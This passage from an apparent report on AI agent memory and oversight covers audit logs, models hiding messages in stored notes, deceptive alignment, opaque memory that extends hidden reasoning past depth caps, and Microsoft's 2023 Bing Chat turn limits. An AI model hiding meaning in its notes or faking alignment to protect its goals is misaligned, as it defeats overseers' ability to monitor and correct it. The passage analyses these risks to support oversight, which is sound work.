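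A developer can regain some control over what agents store. Anthropic's audit log records every change to a shared store, so overseers can still find out what a note contained after an agent deletes it. A read-only store lets agents use information but stops them from adding to it.

Readable notes are useful for oversight only if someone checks them and the words mean what they appear to mean. Training can make that apparent meaning less reliable, as it can for a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can hide messages in text without detection, and expect that fine-tuning a model to do this would eventually succeed. Outer training could encourage hidden meanings in notes if it rewarded them only for raising scores in later sessions, since a private shorthand might raise scores as well as plain English.

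Training of this kind could also affect an agent's goals. Hubinger and colleagues discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal behaves well during training so that training will not change that goal. Among other conditions, this requires the model to have a goal that extends beyond the next weight update. They consider such goals most likely where the training setup encourages them, for example because good performance requires planning across episodes. An agent trained to prepare notes for its next session would have to do some of that planning, though it would not necessarily acquire such a goal. Training creates no such incentive for an agent that only receives a memory tool afterwards.

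### Unreadable memory and hidden depth

The effect of external memory on a cap on hidden computation depends on whether people can read the memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that readable memory leaves opaque serial depth unchanged, because each note ends one hidden chain of computation and begins another. A model can build on a conclusion from last week, but that conclusion is stored in words.

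Opaque memory lets a chain of hidden processing continue across sessions. The model reads some stored vectors, does more hidden processing and writes back a result that a later session can read and build on. Each pass may be shallow, but a stored item can depend on every pass before it, so limits on layers, width or context length do not cap the chain's total length. If a model as deep as Gemma 3 1B read and rewrote an opaque memory 10,000 times, the hidden chain could be about 45 million operations long.

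One could restore a limit by counting how often the model runs or writes to its memory, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such limits to be too high to give any real assurance. Clearing the memory regularly would shorten the chain, but it would also erase any useful information in the memory. A more practical rule would be to allow memory between sessions only in readable form. This rule would allow OpenAI's encrypted item if it contained text that the company could monitor, but not if it contained activations.

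This rule restricts hidden reasoning much more than it restricts learning. The Reflexion agent would satisfy it, since its memory was entirely English sentences.

### Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft limited how long users could converse with the chatbot in its new Bing search engine. The chatbot was based on an OpenAI model and had just been released in preview. After the first week, the company reported in a post from its *The new Bing & Edge* series that the chatbot could become repetitive or respond in an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suspected this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes adopted the tone of the user's messages.

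Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and its reply. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* gives the date as 17 February. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the system cleared the context so that the model would not "get confused", in the words of another *The new Bing & Edge* post by Microsoft. The company said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

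Microsoft raised the original cap after four days, to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that it did so because many users wanted longer chats back. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported that the limits rose to 20 and 200 in March and to 30 and 300 on 1 June, which made the session limit six times the original after 15 weeks.

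*The new Bing* (2023), an account of Microsoft's approach to responsible AI, lists the cap among the company's measures against harm, under the heading "conversational drift". The episode shows that a developer can impose a short state horizon on a product within days, without retraining the model, and that users may soon press for a longer one.

This case provides much less evidence about inner learning. A model that copies a user's tone is adapting to its context, but not necessarily getting better at anything. Microsoft did not report whether the chatbot had been improving within long sessions or whether the cap stopped any such improvement. It also kept adjusting the system in other ways at the same time, so a later change in behaviour would not have been clear evidence about the cap.

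The cap also counted turns, but inner learning depends on how much information the network receives. Kirsch and colleagues' transformers learned from 99 labelled examples in one sequence, and a user can paste that many short examples into a single message. One session could still influence the next after the context was cleared. Microsoft explains that the model received web search results along with the conversation, so a transcript that someone had posted online could in principle have appeared in those results. Anthropic's memory tool gives a present-day agent a more reliable way to carry information between sessions. An agent that lost its context after every fifth turn could read its own notes at the start of the next.
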